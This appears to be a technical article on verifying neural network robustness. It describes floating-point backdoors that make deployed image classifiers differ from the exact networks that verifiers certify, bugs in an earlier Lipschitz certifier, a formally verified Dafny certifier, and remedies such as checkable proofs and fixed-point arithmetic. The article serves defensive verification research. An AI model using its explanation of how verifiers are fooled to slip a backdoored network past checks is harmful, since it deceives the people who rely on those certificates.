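One of these networks had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The output of another depended on the order in which numbers were added. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11% when it classified one image at a time and 98.11% when it classified ten at a time, with the same weights and images.

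Some networks fooled every verifier tested, including those whose bounds are valid for the exact function, while others fooled only some. An earlier attack, by Zombori and colleagues in 2021, exploited rounding errors in the verifier's own solver. The newer attacks work even if the solver makes no such errors, because they depend on the difference between the exact network and the deployed one.

These backdoors require carefully chosen weights, so they are mainly a danger when someone else supplies the network. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, but it could still matter when the proven margin is almost zero. A rounding error of 0.0001 can't change the label if the verifier has proved a margin of at least 0.5, but it could if the proven margin is only 0.00001.

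### A certifier with a proof of its own code

One remedy for bugs is to prove that the verifier's code is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* for a certifier that uses Lipschitz constants. They wrote it in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each function must guarantee and a program checks that the code does so. They proved that if the certifier approves an output, no input change within a set Euclidean distance can alter the label.

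They were partly motivated by several flaws they found in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. In one test, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in the next. This barely changes the true Lipschitz constant, but a bug made the certifier compute a far smaller one. It reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust at a budget of 1.58. Attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another bug made it certify any output whose scores were all equal as robust at every budget, although the margin is zero.

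The certifier's design also had a problem because it used power iteration to estimate how far a layer can stretch an input. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weight matrix and its transpose. Its estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, whose estimate approaches the true value from above.

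For example, suppose a layer doubles one input and leaves another unchanged, so its true constant is 2. Starting power iteration from the vector $(1,1)$ gives the following values:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Gram iteration replaces the weight matrix $M$ with $M^\top M$ at each step. After $n$ steps, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then takes the square root $n$ more times. Every value in the right-hand column is a valid upper limit, so stopping early only makes the certificate more conservative.

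The verified code uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of test outputs for perturbations of Euclidean size up to 0.3. The unverified certifier reported 95.76%, so the code-level proof reduced the certified share by only 0.02 percentage points. Attacks showed that the true figure is at most 1.72 points higher than 95.74%.

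The method is much less useful on harder images such as those in CIFAR-10, where the network's ordinary accuracy was only 57.7% and computing tight Lipschitz bounds took hours. At a Euclidean budget of 0.141, 35.95% of test images were both correctly classified and certified, compared with 78.1% for the best unverified method, which used a more advanced network. The Dafny certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its sums.

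The verifier's guarantee also has limits. Its proof assumes some standard facts about matrices. Its theorem assumes that the verifier receives the network's exact output scores, but a network running in floating point produces rounded scores. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

### Proofs that another program can check

Verifying all the code of a tool like α,β-CROWN would be an enormous task. Instead, a verifier can output a proof for each answer, which a separate, simpler program checks. For the two-neuron network at $\epsilon = 1.5$, the proof could list the three final cases from branch and bound, with a lower bound of 0.5 for each. The checker would only need to confirm that the cases cover the whole square and that each bound is valid. It would not matter how the verifier chose its splits or whether the code that chose them had bugs.

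Zhou and colleagues note that existing tools of this kind only work with particular verifiers, so they can't check most other verifiers' answers. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition. Until proofs are required, hidden counterexamples remain a practical way to test verifiers.

### Closing the deployment gap

Checkable proofs don't solve the floating-point problem if they still describe the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues suggest that a sound verifier for deployed networks would need strong assumptions about the system. If the deployed network always adds numbers in the same order, with the same precision and rounding, the verifier can follow those operations and compute valid bounds. Changing the hardware or software could then require a new proof.

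Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of digits after the point. Addition then works as it does for whole numbers, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result unless an intermediate total is too large to store. Szász and colleagues point to work that converts networks to this format with a known limit on the rounding error, which a verifier can include in its bounds.

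Attacks run on the deployed system can also reveal failures that a proof about the exact network does not cover. Even an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the backdoor that responds to 32-bit arithmetic, since almost every label is wrong. But the backdoor that was hardest to detect stayed inactive in all eight combinations of library, processor and batch size that Szász and colleagues tried. Tests on those systems would have missed it, although a different order of addition could still activate it.
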